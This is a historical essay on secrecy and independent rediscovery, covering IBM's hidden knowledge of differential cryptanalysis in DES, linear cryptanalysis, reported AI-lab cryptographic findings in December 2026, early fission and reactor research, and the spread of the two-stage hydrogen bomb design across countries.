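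Biham and Shamir's tests of altered ciphers revealed more about the designers. Putting the same eight S-boxes in a different order could make DES much weaker, and changing even one entry in one S-box could help an attacker. The three-bit example shows why small changes matter. If its first two outputs trade places, so that 000 gives 000 and 001 gives 001, no output difference occurs for more than one pair in four, whereas some occurred for two in four before the swap. Over a pattern involving ten such S-boxes, the attacker's chance falls from about one in a thousand to one in a million.

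### What IBM knew in 1974

Biham and Shamir had found that DES resisted their attack unusually well for a cipher of its kind. Coppersmith explained in May 1994 that the IBM team had known the method as early as 1974, called it the "T attack", and designed the S-boxes and the shuffle between rounds to withstand it.

He listed the rules they had followed. For any difference between two inputs to an S-box, at most eight of the 32 pairs may give the same output difference, so every S-box that receives a difference cuts the attacker's chance by at least a factor of four. Other rules make differences spread. If two inputs differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two, and the shuffle sends the four output bits of each S-box to six different S-boxes in the next round. As a result, in most patterns an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round receive a difference.

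The exception was the pattern with three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. The team recognised it as the attacker's best option and arranged the S-boxes to make it as unlikely as they could. They reached a probability of 35/8192, or about 1 in 234, which is the same probability Biham and Shamir later faced. IBM had therefore understood the method in detail, including the pattern that outsiders would use sixteen years later.

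Coppersmith wrote after the method was public, and he admitted to strong opinions about DES. But anyone can check part of his account by comparing the published S-boxes with his rules. Researchers at Stanford, including Diffie, Hellman and Merkle, had worked out several of the rules from the S-boxes by 1976. His claim that the designers knew the method in 1974 is harder to check, but they can't have learned it much later, because the complete cipher was public by January 1977.

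IBM published the algorithm but not the reasons for its design. According to Coppersmith, the decision followed discussions with the NSA. Publishing the design rules would have revealed the attack, which worked against many ciphers, and this would "weaken the competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries" in cryptography. In an interview quoted in Wikipedia's article *Data Encryption Standard*, Walter Tuchman, another member of the team, recalled that IBM numbered its documents and locked them in safes because the government considered them classified.

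The stated reason suggests that the NSA already knew the method, or at least saw its value immediately. Nobody has published enough to settle which. Tuchman insisted that IBM had developed DES without NSA dictation, while the agency's historians say the NSA helped strengthen the S-boxes. If IBM found the attack unaided and the NSA already had it, then a small commercial team rediscovered a government secret within a few years of starting to design ciphers. The long lag would then apply only to people outside that work. If the NSA gave IBM a hint, IBM did not rediscover the attack independently.

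### Why it took outsiders so long

The sixteen years run from when IBM knew of the method to when it was published. The rediscovery lag was closer to fourteen years, because Biham and Shamir had been investigating the method since 1988. That same year, Bert den Boer published an attack that used some of the same ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Even on the most sceptical reading, that IBM knew of the method only from 1977, when the cipher was published, the lag was eleven years.

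The shortage of researchers outside governments must have slowed rediscovery, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same small community rediscovered public-key cryptography in half the time or less.

A better explanation is that nobody had told outsiders what to look for. The MIT group had Diffie and Hellman's description of a public-key system to work from, but outsiders had no such description of an attack that used pairs of messages. Many researchers tried to attack DES, but it was a poor place to discover this method because IBM had made the telltale differences so rare that someone who tried a few pairs on the full cipher would have seen nothing interesting.

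IBM had strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, which also made the method harder to discover by studying DES. It was much easier to find in FEAL. Sean Murphy's 1990 attack on the four-round version of FEAL needed only 20 chosen plaintexts, compared with 2^47 for DES. The method surfaced soon after the appearance of a prominent cipher that lacked this protection. This is only one case, but it suggests that the chance of rediscovery depended heavily on which ciphers researchers could study.

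IBM's silence about its design rules was a clue that it knew of an unpublished attack, but many critics took it as a sign that the designers had planted a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages. They looked for a flaw in DES and missed the evidence in its S-boxes of a general attack on other ciphers. If IBM had announced that DES was protected against an unpublished attack, outsiders would have had a reason to search for one, even without knowing the method's name.

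Outsiders got a hint of that kind in 1989, when Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES at the Securicom conference without revealing how it worked. Murphy published the method the next year, shortly before Biham and Shamir did. The demonstration may have prompted him, but den Boer's attack on FEAL was a more obvious starting point. His paper is therefore weak evidence of how fast people rediscover a method once they know it exists.

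### Linear cryptanalysis

In 1993 an outsider, Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric, introduced linear cryptanalysis, an attack that IBM had not fully prepared for. It requires known plaintexts, which are messages the attacker has seen but did not have to choose. The best version needs 2^43 of them for full DES, according to another copy of *Data Encryption Standard*. That is a sixteenth of the number the differential attack requires, and known plaintexts are easier to obtain than chosen ones.

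The attacker looks for places where an S-box behaves almost like a linear function. In the three-bit example, the last output bit is always the opposite of the last input bit. Real S-boxes contain weaker relations, which hold somewhat more or less than half the time. The attacker links such relations across the rounds until one equation connects certain message bits, ciphertext bits and key bits. Each message provides one test of the equation. After enough messages, the attacker can tell whether the equation holds more or less than half the time, which reveals the XOR of its key bits.

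IBM's designers had partly foreseen this, with a rule that no single output bit of an S-box should be close to a linear function of the input bits. Coppersmith wrote that a stronger rule, covering combinations of output bits, would have been more useful, but that as far as he remembered it was not among the criteria. Matsui's attack exploited that gap. In the fifth S-box, one input bit equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs, whereas an unbiased relation would hold for 32.

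Coppersmith thought that the weaker rule had still helped DES, and that the attack was no practical danger because collecting so many messages under one key would be a huge undertaking. But IBM's lead of about fourteen years on one method left the team with only a partial defence against the next, although a better rule would have been easy to state. This doesn't show that the NSA was equally unprepared, because Coppersmith could describe the criteria IBM used but not everything the agency knew and chose not to mention.

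### The unpublished weaknesses reported in December 2026

A similar question arose on 2 December 2026, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance told operators to remove certain algorithms but did not describe any of them as broken or weakened.

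The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He told Martin and other journalists that his agency had learned of it through classified channels, but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

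These announcements show that two laboratories have unpublished results that both governments take seriously. They do not show whether the laboratories found the same weakness, which was first, or whether either had heard of the other's work. If the weakness was the same, the phrase "in recent months" means the discoveries were at most months apart, but they may be less independent than they look because the laboratories may have used similar AI models.

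It is also unclear whether an intelligence agency had the result first. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA has long known of a weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves, a kind of public-key cryptography that protects much internet traffic. In 2015 the agency left those curves off its list of algorithms for top-secret information. In 2026 it recommended the algorithms on that list as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to the new encryption.

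If Wang is right, the secret lasted about eleven years and the case closely parallels DES. But the evidence is weak. An agency that knew of no attack might also have preferred larger keys as a precaution, and larger keys are a natural stopgap against many newly discovered attacks. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which also counts against the theory, though he may not know everything the NSA knows. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that only people with access to classified information can say whether the agency already knew.

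## Nuclear fission and the chain reaction, 1938–1942

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, into two lighter ones. Two chemists in Berlin discovered it in December 1938. Within eighteen months physicists had found nearly all the basic ideas behind nuclear reactors and atomic bombs, and those in different countries often reached the same idea within weeks or months of one another. At first they published freely, unlike the cryptographers at GCHQ and IBM. As secrecy gradually ended this exchange, each country had to work out the ideas it lacked on its own or steal them.

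### Fission and its confirmation

Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium in 1934 by bombarding it with neutrons, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus was breaking apart, but she offered no proof and had little influence, according to Ord (2022) in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. *On the belated discovery of fission*, in Physics Today, reports that two of Fermi's collaborators later thought fission could have been discovered by 1935. Physicists and chemists had the tools to discover it for about four years before they recognized it.

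Using chemical analysis, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann kept finding barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, among the products of bombarding uranium with neutrons. Hahn wrote about it on 19 December to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, and three days later he and Strassmann submitted a paper. Stuewer (1985), in *Bringing the news of fission to America*, reconstructed the next few weeks from letters. Over Christmas, Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that a nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds the drop together, but the electric charge of a uranium nucleus almost cancels that tension, so a single extra neutron can make the nucleus split.

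The fragments fly apart with enough energy to produce large electrical pulses in a detector. Frisch first saw these pulses in Copenhagen on 13 January 1939. Niels Bohr and his colleague Léon Rosenfeld had already sailed for New York with news of the discovery and its explanation, and Rosenfeld told physicists in Princeton on the evening they landed. A team at Columbia University detected the fragments on 25 January. Teams at Johns Hopkins University and the Carnegie Institution did so on 28 January, and Luis Alvarez followed in Berkeley on 31 January after reading about fission in a newspaper.

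The three East Coast teams did not know that Frisch had been first, because his letter to Bohr arrived only on 2 February. But all of them were following up Hahn and Strassmann's result, so their discoveries had a common source. They are good evidence of how fast a competent laboratory can act on news, but they don't show how soon anyone else would have discovered fission.

### The extra neutrons

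A chain reaction occurs if each fission releases neutrons that split further nuclei. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret, and Lev Landau had the same idea in the Soviet Union in 1934. According to Ord, they were the only two people to think of it in the six years before the news of fission. After the news, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility within about a week. Rediscovery had become much more likely because fission supplied the foundation the idea had lacked.

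Showing that fission releases neutrons was harder, because experimenters had to distinguish a few new neutrons from the many used to cause the fissions. Only researchers in Paris and at Columbia tried. Joliot-Curie, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski published their result from Paris in mid-March 1939. Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia had found the same thing and sent off their own papers on 16 March. Letters from Szilard and Fermi in early February had told the French that they had competition, but both sides were working from the news of fission and neither needed the other's result.

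According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard came close to persuading physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Columbia delayed its papers, leading British physicists offered support, and the Carnegie group agreed to hold back future work. But the pact failed when Joliot-Curie's team refused to join, partly because they doubted that everyone would keep to it. A mistaken press report that the Carnegie group had announced the discovery in February also contributed to their refusal. That group had seen only the neutrons that radioactive fragments give off some seconds after fission, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction.

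On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The Columbia estimate was about two, and the true figure is about 2.5. Weart found that the French paper led scientists in Britain and Germany to approach their governments, and it may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

### A formula found at least six times

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that slow neutrons split easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to capture neutrons before they slow down. A reactor therefore needs a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Physicists called their early reactors and test assemblies piles. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, counted about 90 piles in six countries by the end of 1946, including models that contained no uranium.

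Whether a pile works depends on the multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For a pile so large that hardly any neutrons escape from its surface, *k* is the product of four factors:

*k* = *f* × *η* × *ε* × *p*

The values below are typical textbook figures for natural uranium in graphite. Start with 100 slow neutrons.

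1. Uranium absorbs 88 of them and the graphite absorbs the other 12, so *f* = 0.88.
2. Each slow neutron absorbed in uranium yields 1.33 new fast ones on average (*η*), which makes 117. The figure is well below 2.5 because many absorptions do not cause fission.
3. A few fast neutrons split nuclei before they slow down, which adds about 3% (*ε* = 1.03) and brings the total to just over 120.
4. About 89% slow down without being lost to uranium-238 on the way (*p* = 0.89), which leaves 107.

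So *k* is about 1.07. After a hundred generations at that rate, 1,000 neutrons would become almost 870,000.

Weart (1977), in *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors*, found that physicists in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently derived this four-factor formula at least six times, while wartime secrecy kept them from sharing results. In an earlier article, he reported that groups in all four countries concluded between June 1939 and February 1940, at most eight months apart, that a reactor would work if they could find a suitable moderator.

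The groups rediscovered the formula without seeing one another's work, although they all started from the same published physics. The formula is also fairly easy to rediscover, because it lists what can happen to a neutron and multiplies the chances. Weart was more struck by how differently the groups used it. Most ignored it, and only the French and Fermi's team in Chicago combined it with experiments, in quite different ways. He concluded that simultaneous discovery does not prove that physics had to develop along a single path.

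The layout of the piles supports him. If the uranium sits in separate lumps, neutrons can slow down in the moderator, away from the uranium-238, and *p* rises. Fermi and Szilard each saw in July 1939 that a uniform mixture was wasteful, and within days Szilard had thought of a lattice of uranium spheres. The French tried a lattice in January 1940. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) reports that in Germany, Werner Heisenberg long preferred flat plates, which made the calculations easier, even though his colleague Kurt Diebner had a better design with cubes.

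In 1940 Soviet physicists, who considered only uniform mixtures, calculated that a reactor would need uranium enriched in uranium-235, which put it out of reach. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. Ord writes that the Soviet team then found the lattice almost immediately. This is a clear case of prompted rediscovery, because the team had missed the idea for more than three years and found it only after learning that their negative result must be wrong.

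### Two ways to make a bomb

A reactor is too slow to serve as a bomb, because heat would push the uranium apart before more than a small part of it had split. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, then in Birmingham, described a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 that would use fast neutrons and need no moderator. Neutrons arise throughout a lump of uranium but escape only through its surface, so a larger lump loses a smaller share of them. Above a certain size, the critical mass, the reaction grows explosively. Frisch and Peierls thought a kilogram or so would be enough, which made a bomb look practical. Their physics was sound, although the Hiroshima bomb needed more than 60 kilograms.

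Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum within a few days, but other countries were slow to reach the same idea of a fast-neutron bomb. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, note that an American review committee was still considering slow-neutron bombs in May 1941, although American scientists had been party to the British discussions. According to Ord, the Americans understood the problem and its solution only after the British explained them. German physicists never produced a comparable design. Soviet physicists did work out that a bomb needs fast neutrons, so the idea was a multiple discovery, but most of the world's nuclear physicists failed to find it despite having good reason to look.

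The other route uses element 94, later named plutonium. When uranium-238 captures a neutron, it turns into element 93 and then into element 94, which slow neutrons split as readily as they split uranium-235. Chemists can extract plutonium from used reactor fuel because it is a different element from uranium, whereas separating uranium-235 from uranium-238 requires enormous plants. Louis Turner of Princeton worked this out in May 1940 and asked Szilard whether to publish, and Szilard persuaded him to wait.

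In Germany, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker independently had nearly the same idea that summer, but he thought the useful element was 93. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley had just published their discovery of element 93 and its decay in the *Physical Review*, apparently without realizing what it meant for bombs. The journal reached Berlin in July or August, and von Weizsäcker's colleagues learned from it that the explosive would be element 94. British physicists had the theory by early 1941. Soviet physicists had access to the same article but overlooked it until 1943, when spies drew their attention to plutonium.

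| Idea | First | Next | Gap | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron chain reaction | Szilard, 1933 | Landau, 1934 | About a year | Blind |
| Fission of uranium | Hahn and Strassmann, December 1938 | None | – | – |
| Detection of the fragments | Frisch, 13 January 1939 | Columbia, 25 January 1939 | 12 days | Shared source |
| Extra neutrons | Paris, March 1939 | Columbia, March 1939 | Days | Shared source |
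| Reactor with a moderator | Four countries, June 1939 to February 1940 | – | Up to 8 months | Blind |
| Uranium in a lattice | Szilard, July 1939 | Paris, January 1940; Soviet Union, 1943 | 6 months; over 3 years | Blind; prompted |
| Fast-neutron bomb | Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | Soviet physicists, date uncertain | Unknown | Blind |
| Element 94 as an explosive | Turner, May 1940 | Von Weizsäcker, summer 1940 | 2 to 3 months | Blind, then corrected from print |

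### The graphite measurements

Graphite was much easier to obtain than heavy water, so it mattered how many neutrons carbon absorbed. Physicists express this as a cross section, the effective target area of a nucleus, which they often measure in millibarns (thousandths of a barn). In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson obtained 3.0 millibarns for carbon, low enough for a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the number secret. Fermi lost his temper, but he gave way after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw their work, eventually took Szilard's side.

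Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the corresponding German measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941, using the purest graphite Siemens made in quantity. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) retraces the measurement from the original reports.

1. Bothe and Jensen placed a neutron source in a sphere of tightly packed graphite and measured how far the neutrons spread. From this they calculated an absorption of 9.2 millibarns.
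2. They burned some of the graphite and found that the impurities in the ash accounted for 1.7 millibarns.
3. They subtracted one from the other and attributed the remaining 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1, to the carbon itself.

The modern figure for carbon under these conditions is about 3.2. Some of the discrepancy arose because physicists on both sides used too low a value in the calculation for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which inflated the measured absorption by roughly 20%. The rest came mainly from boron. A boron nucleus absorbs over 200,000 times as many slow neutrons as a carbon nucleus, so a few parts per million are enough to spoil graphite. Much of the boron escaped when Bothe burned his sample, so he attributed the boron's absorption to the carbon.

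The four-factor formula shows why this was so damaging. Suppose the earlier example used the best American graphite, which the Americans measured at 5.0 millibarns. Graphite at 9.2 millibarns absorbs 1.84 times as many neutrons. For every 88 neutrons that the uranium absorbs, the graphite absorbs 22 instead of 12, and *f* falls from 0.88 to 0.80. If nothing else changes, *k* falls from 1.07 to 0.975. After a hundred generations, 1,000 neutrons would fall to about 80.

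With these numbers, *k* reaches 1 when the graphite's absorption cross-section is about 8 millibarns. Karl-Heinz Höcker, a German theorist, had put the limit at 7.8. Bothe's figure for the carbon alone was close to that, so he concluded that even the purest graphite would hardly work. If he had known how little carbon itself absorbed, he would have had a reason to look for cleaner graphite. A designer can also raise *f* by using less graphite for each kilogram of uranium, but then fewer neutrons slow down without being captured, and *p* falls.

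The Americans ran into the same puzzle at almost the same time. In early January 1941, Fermi measured the ash of another graphite and found less than half the absorption that its known boron content implied. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping as vapour, but the physicist at the graphite maker National Carbon who had measured the boron content thought any such loss would be small. In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle suspected much the same as Szilard, and in April he detected the boron that Bothe had ruled out. The two programmes had independently come up with similar explanations within a few months of each other.

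The encouraging American figure of 3.0 was partly luck. Fermi's commercial graphite also contained boron and should have given a higher reading, but flaws in his method probably lowered the result. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9. The French built a graphite pile in Grenoble in late 1939, and its results did not look promising either. British physicists also rejected graphite until the Americans corrected them.

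#### How much the error decided

Weart thought in 1976 that publication of Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Heisenberg blamed Bothe, and told an interviewer in 1967 that air between the graphite blocks had ruined Bothe's experiment. Reed's survey likewise attributes the German project's turn towards heavy water to an experimental error.

Popp and de Klerk argued in 2023 that the Germans need not have given up graphite even if they trusted Bothe. They cite a 1980 analysis by the reactor expert Lothar Koester, who found that the experiment would have been possible with more graphite. They also cite letters from 1947 in which Siemens said it could have made purer material. They think the decision set the Germans back two years, and they suspect that the physicists did not really want to succeed.

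Park and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They recalculate the Siemens graphite's absorption cross section as 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 to 5.5 for the American grades, and find that air gaps made no real difference. The best graphite came from petroleum coke, and German imports of it from the United States had stopped in January 1940. Coke of all kinds was scarce because steelmakers needed it. Park and colleagues also cite a 1980 calculation, apparently Koester's, but as evidence that a reactor with Siemens graphite would have been impractically large.

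In 2026 Popp and de Klerk, now writing with Reed, accepted much of this. They called Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct" and said heavy water was the right choice. That goes too far. Bothe's figure for the Siemens graphite was about 20% too high, and his figure for carbon, which made the search for cleaner graphite look pointless, was more than twice the modern one. They also date the army's decision to May 1940, eight months before the measurement they say it was based on.

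American secrecy probably mattered less than Weart supposed. Fermi's number would have been most useful to the Germans in early 1941, when it could have alerted them that something was wrong with the sample. By February 1942 the army knew about the boron but still rejected graphite, believing that nobody could make a purer kind. Ord adds that Soviet physicists had published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, which other countries seem to have overlooked. Keeping the American value secret may have prolonged German confusion by about a year, but it did not cause the shortage of clean coke.

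The Americans overcame the same problem by finding a better raw material. In the winter of 1941–42, two physicists visited a Pennsylvania company that made graphite from exceptionally pure local petroleum coke. A test pile containing a batch of this graphite reached a *k* of 0.995 in May 1942. National Carbon then made graphite from the same coke, using hotter furnaces and longer heating, and Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December.

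### What the silence gave away

By mid-1940 Szilard had most of the secrecy he wanted. He had held back his own reactor paper in February and work by Anderson, Fermi and Turner that spring. McMillan and Abelson's June article drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government involvement.

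Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. According to the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books, the lack of any American response to that discovery helped convince Soviet scientists that the United States was working on a bomb. In early 1942, Flerov noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, which seems too early.

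Flerov had learned that well-informed people thought work on a bomb worth hiding, but not how to build one, so his letter could only prompt a search for a method. Its effect is hard to judge because spies were also sending Moscow reports of the British work. The Soviet programme grew modestly from 1942 and expanded greatly after the bombing of Hiroshima, which proved that the effort could succeed.

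Just after the war, the US government published an official account of the bomb project, known as the Smyth Report. Its first version contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The editors cut the sentence from the next version. Ord writes that Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realised that the problem must be important.

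### From the ideas to the bomb

In mid-1942 the German and American reactor projects were still roughly level. Popp, de Klerk and Reed point out that both had just built piles that produced more neutrons than they absorbed, but neither pile could yet sustain a reaction on its own. The Leipzig pile held about 570 kilograms of uranium and 140 kilograms of heavy water. Fermi's pile contained about 32,000 kilograms of graphite, and by December he had over ten times as much.

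Germany never caught up. Its main source of heavy water, a plant in occupied Norway, initially supplied 10 kilograms a month. The last German pile, in 1945, had about 1,400 kilograms and could not sustain a chain reaction. The first American heavy-water reactor had used about 6,300 kilograms the year before. Popp and de Klerk put the German workforce at under a hundred people and note that the project used none of the 370 tonnes of uranium oxide that Germany had seized in Belgium.

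The American project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost $1.83 billion by August 1945. By Ord's estimate, only about 8% of the spending went on scientific research. Most went on building and running plants to produce uranium-235 and plutonium. That share understates the value of the research, because no country could quickly hire more first-rate physicists. But the cost of the plants helps to explain why von Weizsäcker's idea, which came within about three months of Turner's, was of so little use to Germany. The United States took just over five years to get from Turner's paper to the first test of a plutonium bomb, on 16 July 1945.

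The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after the United States. By then it had long known the main ideas. Soviet spies had passed on some 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The material included the American method for setting off plutonium, in which explosives compress the metal until it becomes critical. Two spies supplied the design separately, which reassured Soviet leaders that it was not a trick. Soviet engineers copied it for their first bomb. Their first reactor, which started at the end of 1946, also followed an American design that spies had obtained.

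The four-year gap therefore measures a lead in capability over a rival that already had most of the necessary knowledge. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without spies, but probably would have needed somewhat longer. Much of the delay came from obtaining uranium, building reactors and organising a large industry in a country devastated by the war. Soviet engineers copied the American design, so the 1949 test cannot show how soon they would have developed their own. Historians face a similar difficulty with the hydrogen bomb.

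## The two-stage hydrogen bomb in five countries

A hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join together. In all modern designs, radiation from an exploding fission bomb compresses and ignites a separate charge of fusion fuel. American physicists had this idea in 1951, and by 1967 physicists in the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had it too. All five governments kept it secret, so each newcomer had to work it out unless somebody passed it on.

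The first atomic bombs combined many ideas, and it is hard to say which missing idea held a country back. The hydrogen bomb is a simpler case because so much depended on a single idea. Physicists in all five countries spent years on designs that lacked it, and each country tested a successful bomb within about two years of finding it.

### The American idea

Since the war, the physicist Edward Teller had hoped to ignite part of a mass of fusion fuel with a fission bomb and let the burning spread through the rest. This design is now called the Classical Super. President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, although nobody knew how to make one. Computer simulations that year showed the Classical Super would not work.

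In February 1951 Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos laboratory, proposed a bomb in two stages, and Teller added that radiation could compress the second stage. The American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026) dates their joint report to 9 March. The first test, code-named Mike, followed on 1 November 1952. Its yield was over 10 megatons, equal to the energy of more than 10 million tons of TNT.

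The physicist Hans Bethe later testified that the idea was a stroke of genius that nobody could have planned (Gorelik 2020, *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*). If Bethe was right, other countries should have found it hard to repeat.

### The Soviet Union

Before their two-stage bomb, Soviet physicists tested a different kind of hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov's *Sloika*, or layer cake, had layers of fusion fuel and uranium around a fission core. It exploded on 12 August 1953 with a yield of 400 kilotons, about 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. Some histories date the Soviet hydrogen bomb to this test, although the layer cake had only one stage and its designers could not increase its power indefinitely.

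*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) traces the two-stage idea through Soviet archives to a short memo that Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich wrote in January 1954, two years and ten months after the American report. Wellerstein and Geist suspect that the idea grew out of the layer cake. Ordinary explosives could not compress the layer cake enough, so the Soviet physicists thought of using a fission bomb, at first through its shock wave and later through its radiation. The Soviets tested a two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955, three years after Mike.

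Many writers have doubted that Soviet scientists arrived at the two-stage design on their own. Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Moscow detailed accounts of the American work as it stood in 1946, including a design by Fuchs and John von Neumann that already used radiation for compression in some form. In 1952 Bethe argued that the successful idea was so different from this earlier work that anything Fuchs knew would have been irrelevant or misleading. Teller replied that the two were not so different. Their dispute was also political, because Teller blamed Robert Oppenheimer and others for delaying the American programme, and the delay would have looked dangerous if the Soviet Union already had the main idea.

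De Geer (2018), in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, supports Teller's side by citing Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, who said that Fuchs did pass on the idea of compression by radiation. That may be true of the 1946 design, but the Americans had the same design in their own files and still took five years to reach the two-stage idea, so Fuchs's reports can't have made that idea obvious.

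Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, and Danny Stillman of Los Alamos attributed the Soviet hydrogen bomb to an unidentified spy at the laboratory. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reported that historians called their case sketchy but worth investigating. Harold Agnew, who worked on Mike and later directed Los Alamos, also suspected spies because the Soviet programme moved so quickly. But The Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009) noted that nobody had documented any major spying on the American hydrogen bomb project.

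Fallout was another possible source, since Bethe thought careful analysis of it could reveal how strongly a bomb had compressed its fuel. Wellerstein and Geist have good evidence against both theories. Even after Soviet physicists had a two-stage design, they were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way. They would probably have known if they had had a well-placed spy or had analyzed the fallout successfully. If a spy had supplied the idea, the security services would also have had a motive to claim the credit, because Sakharov became a prominent dissident.

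The Soviet discovery was therefore probably independent, although Mike had already shown that some kind of very powerful hydrogen bomb was possible. *Thermonuclear milestones* (Physics Today, 1996), which came from the Russian weapons centre, also concluded that espionage helped the early work but that Soviet physicists developed many important ideas themselves.

The American lead in usable weapons was shorter than its lead in the two-stage idea. The Soviet layer cake fitted into an aircraft in 1953, whereas the American Mike device weighed about 80 tons. By August 1955 Soviet designers had a larger layer cake ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. It needed about four times as much nuclear material as the two-stage bomb, so they abandoned it once that bomb worked. Without the two-stage idea, the Soviet Union would probably still have had megaton weapons, but they would have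 cost much more.

### Britain

The British Cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb in July 1954. *Questions on the British H-Bomb* (Norris, 1992) reports that in January 1955 Churchill told President Eisenhower that British experts were confident they had the secret. They had only part of it. When the theoretical physicist John Ward joined the Aldermaston weapons laboratory in June 1955, its head, William Penney, told him that the American bomb had separate fission and fusion stages, and Ward had to work out the rest of the design.

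Aldermaston may have learned this much from American hydrogen bomb tests. Norris points out that British aircraft sampled the clouds from those tests in the spring of 1954. Dombey (2020), in *John Ward*, thinks Penney probably picked it up on visits to Los Alamos. In either case, Britain did not discover the whole idea independently.

It is also unclear who supplied the missing part. Dombey, a physicist who knew Ward, argues that Ward worked out compression by radiation largely on his own in the second half of 1955. Lorna Arnold, Aldermaston's official historian, concluded that Ward's concept was not the basis of the bombs Britain tested. Her successor, Kate Pyne, thought he had "possibly" contributed the idea but saw the work as a team effort. Ward wrote none of the 123 papers that Aldermaston's theorists produced in 1955, so Dombey relies on Ward's recollections and on a colleague's paper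 that Dombey believes reported Ward's results. Dombey's reconstruction is plausible, but the documents that might settle the question are still classified.

Aldermaston's scientists also studied fallout from the Soviet test of November 1955 and confirmed that the bomb had two stages. By April 1956 they had a design recognisable as a forerunner of the later British bombs. Britain completed the idea about five years after the United States, with help from both American and Soviet tests.

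The date of Britain's first success is also disputed. A test on 15 May 1957 fell short of its expected yield. In *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, published in the London Review of Books, Dombey and the historian Eric Grove argued that none of the four tests that year involved a true hydrogen bomb. *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy*, from the defence think tank RUSI, counters that compression by radiation produced most of the energy even in the May test. Historians usually count the test of 8 November 1957 as the first full success. Counting the next candidate instead, a test in April 1958, would add only five months to the lag.

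### China

In December 1960, nearly four years before its first atomic test, China set up a small group to study the theory of the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its promised help with nuclear weapons in 1959. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) reconstructs what followed, largely from Chinese memoirs.

Information from abroad mostly misled the Chinese. They had obtained incomplete data on the Soviet layer cake, though it is unclear how, and spent about a year studying the design before concluding that it could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb. They returned to it in 1965 for lack of anything better. They also tried a design similar to the Classical Super, but it failed too. By some accounts, Fuchs had shared his thoughts on hydrogen bombs with the Chinese physicist Qian Sanqiang in East Germany in 1959, and Zhang allows that this may have influenced the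 second design.

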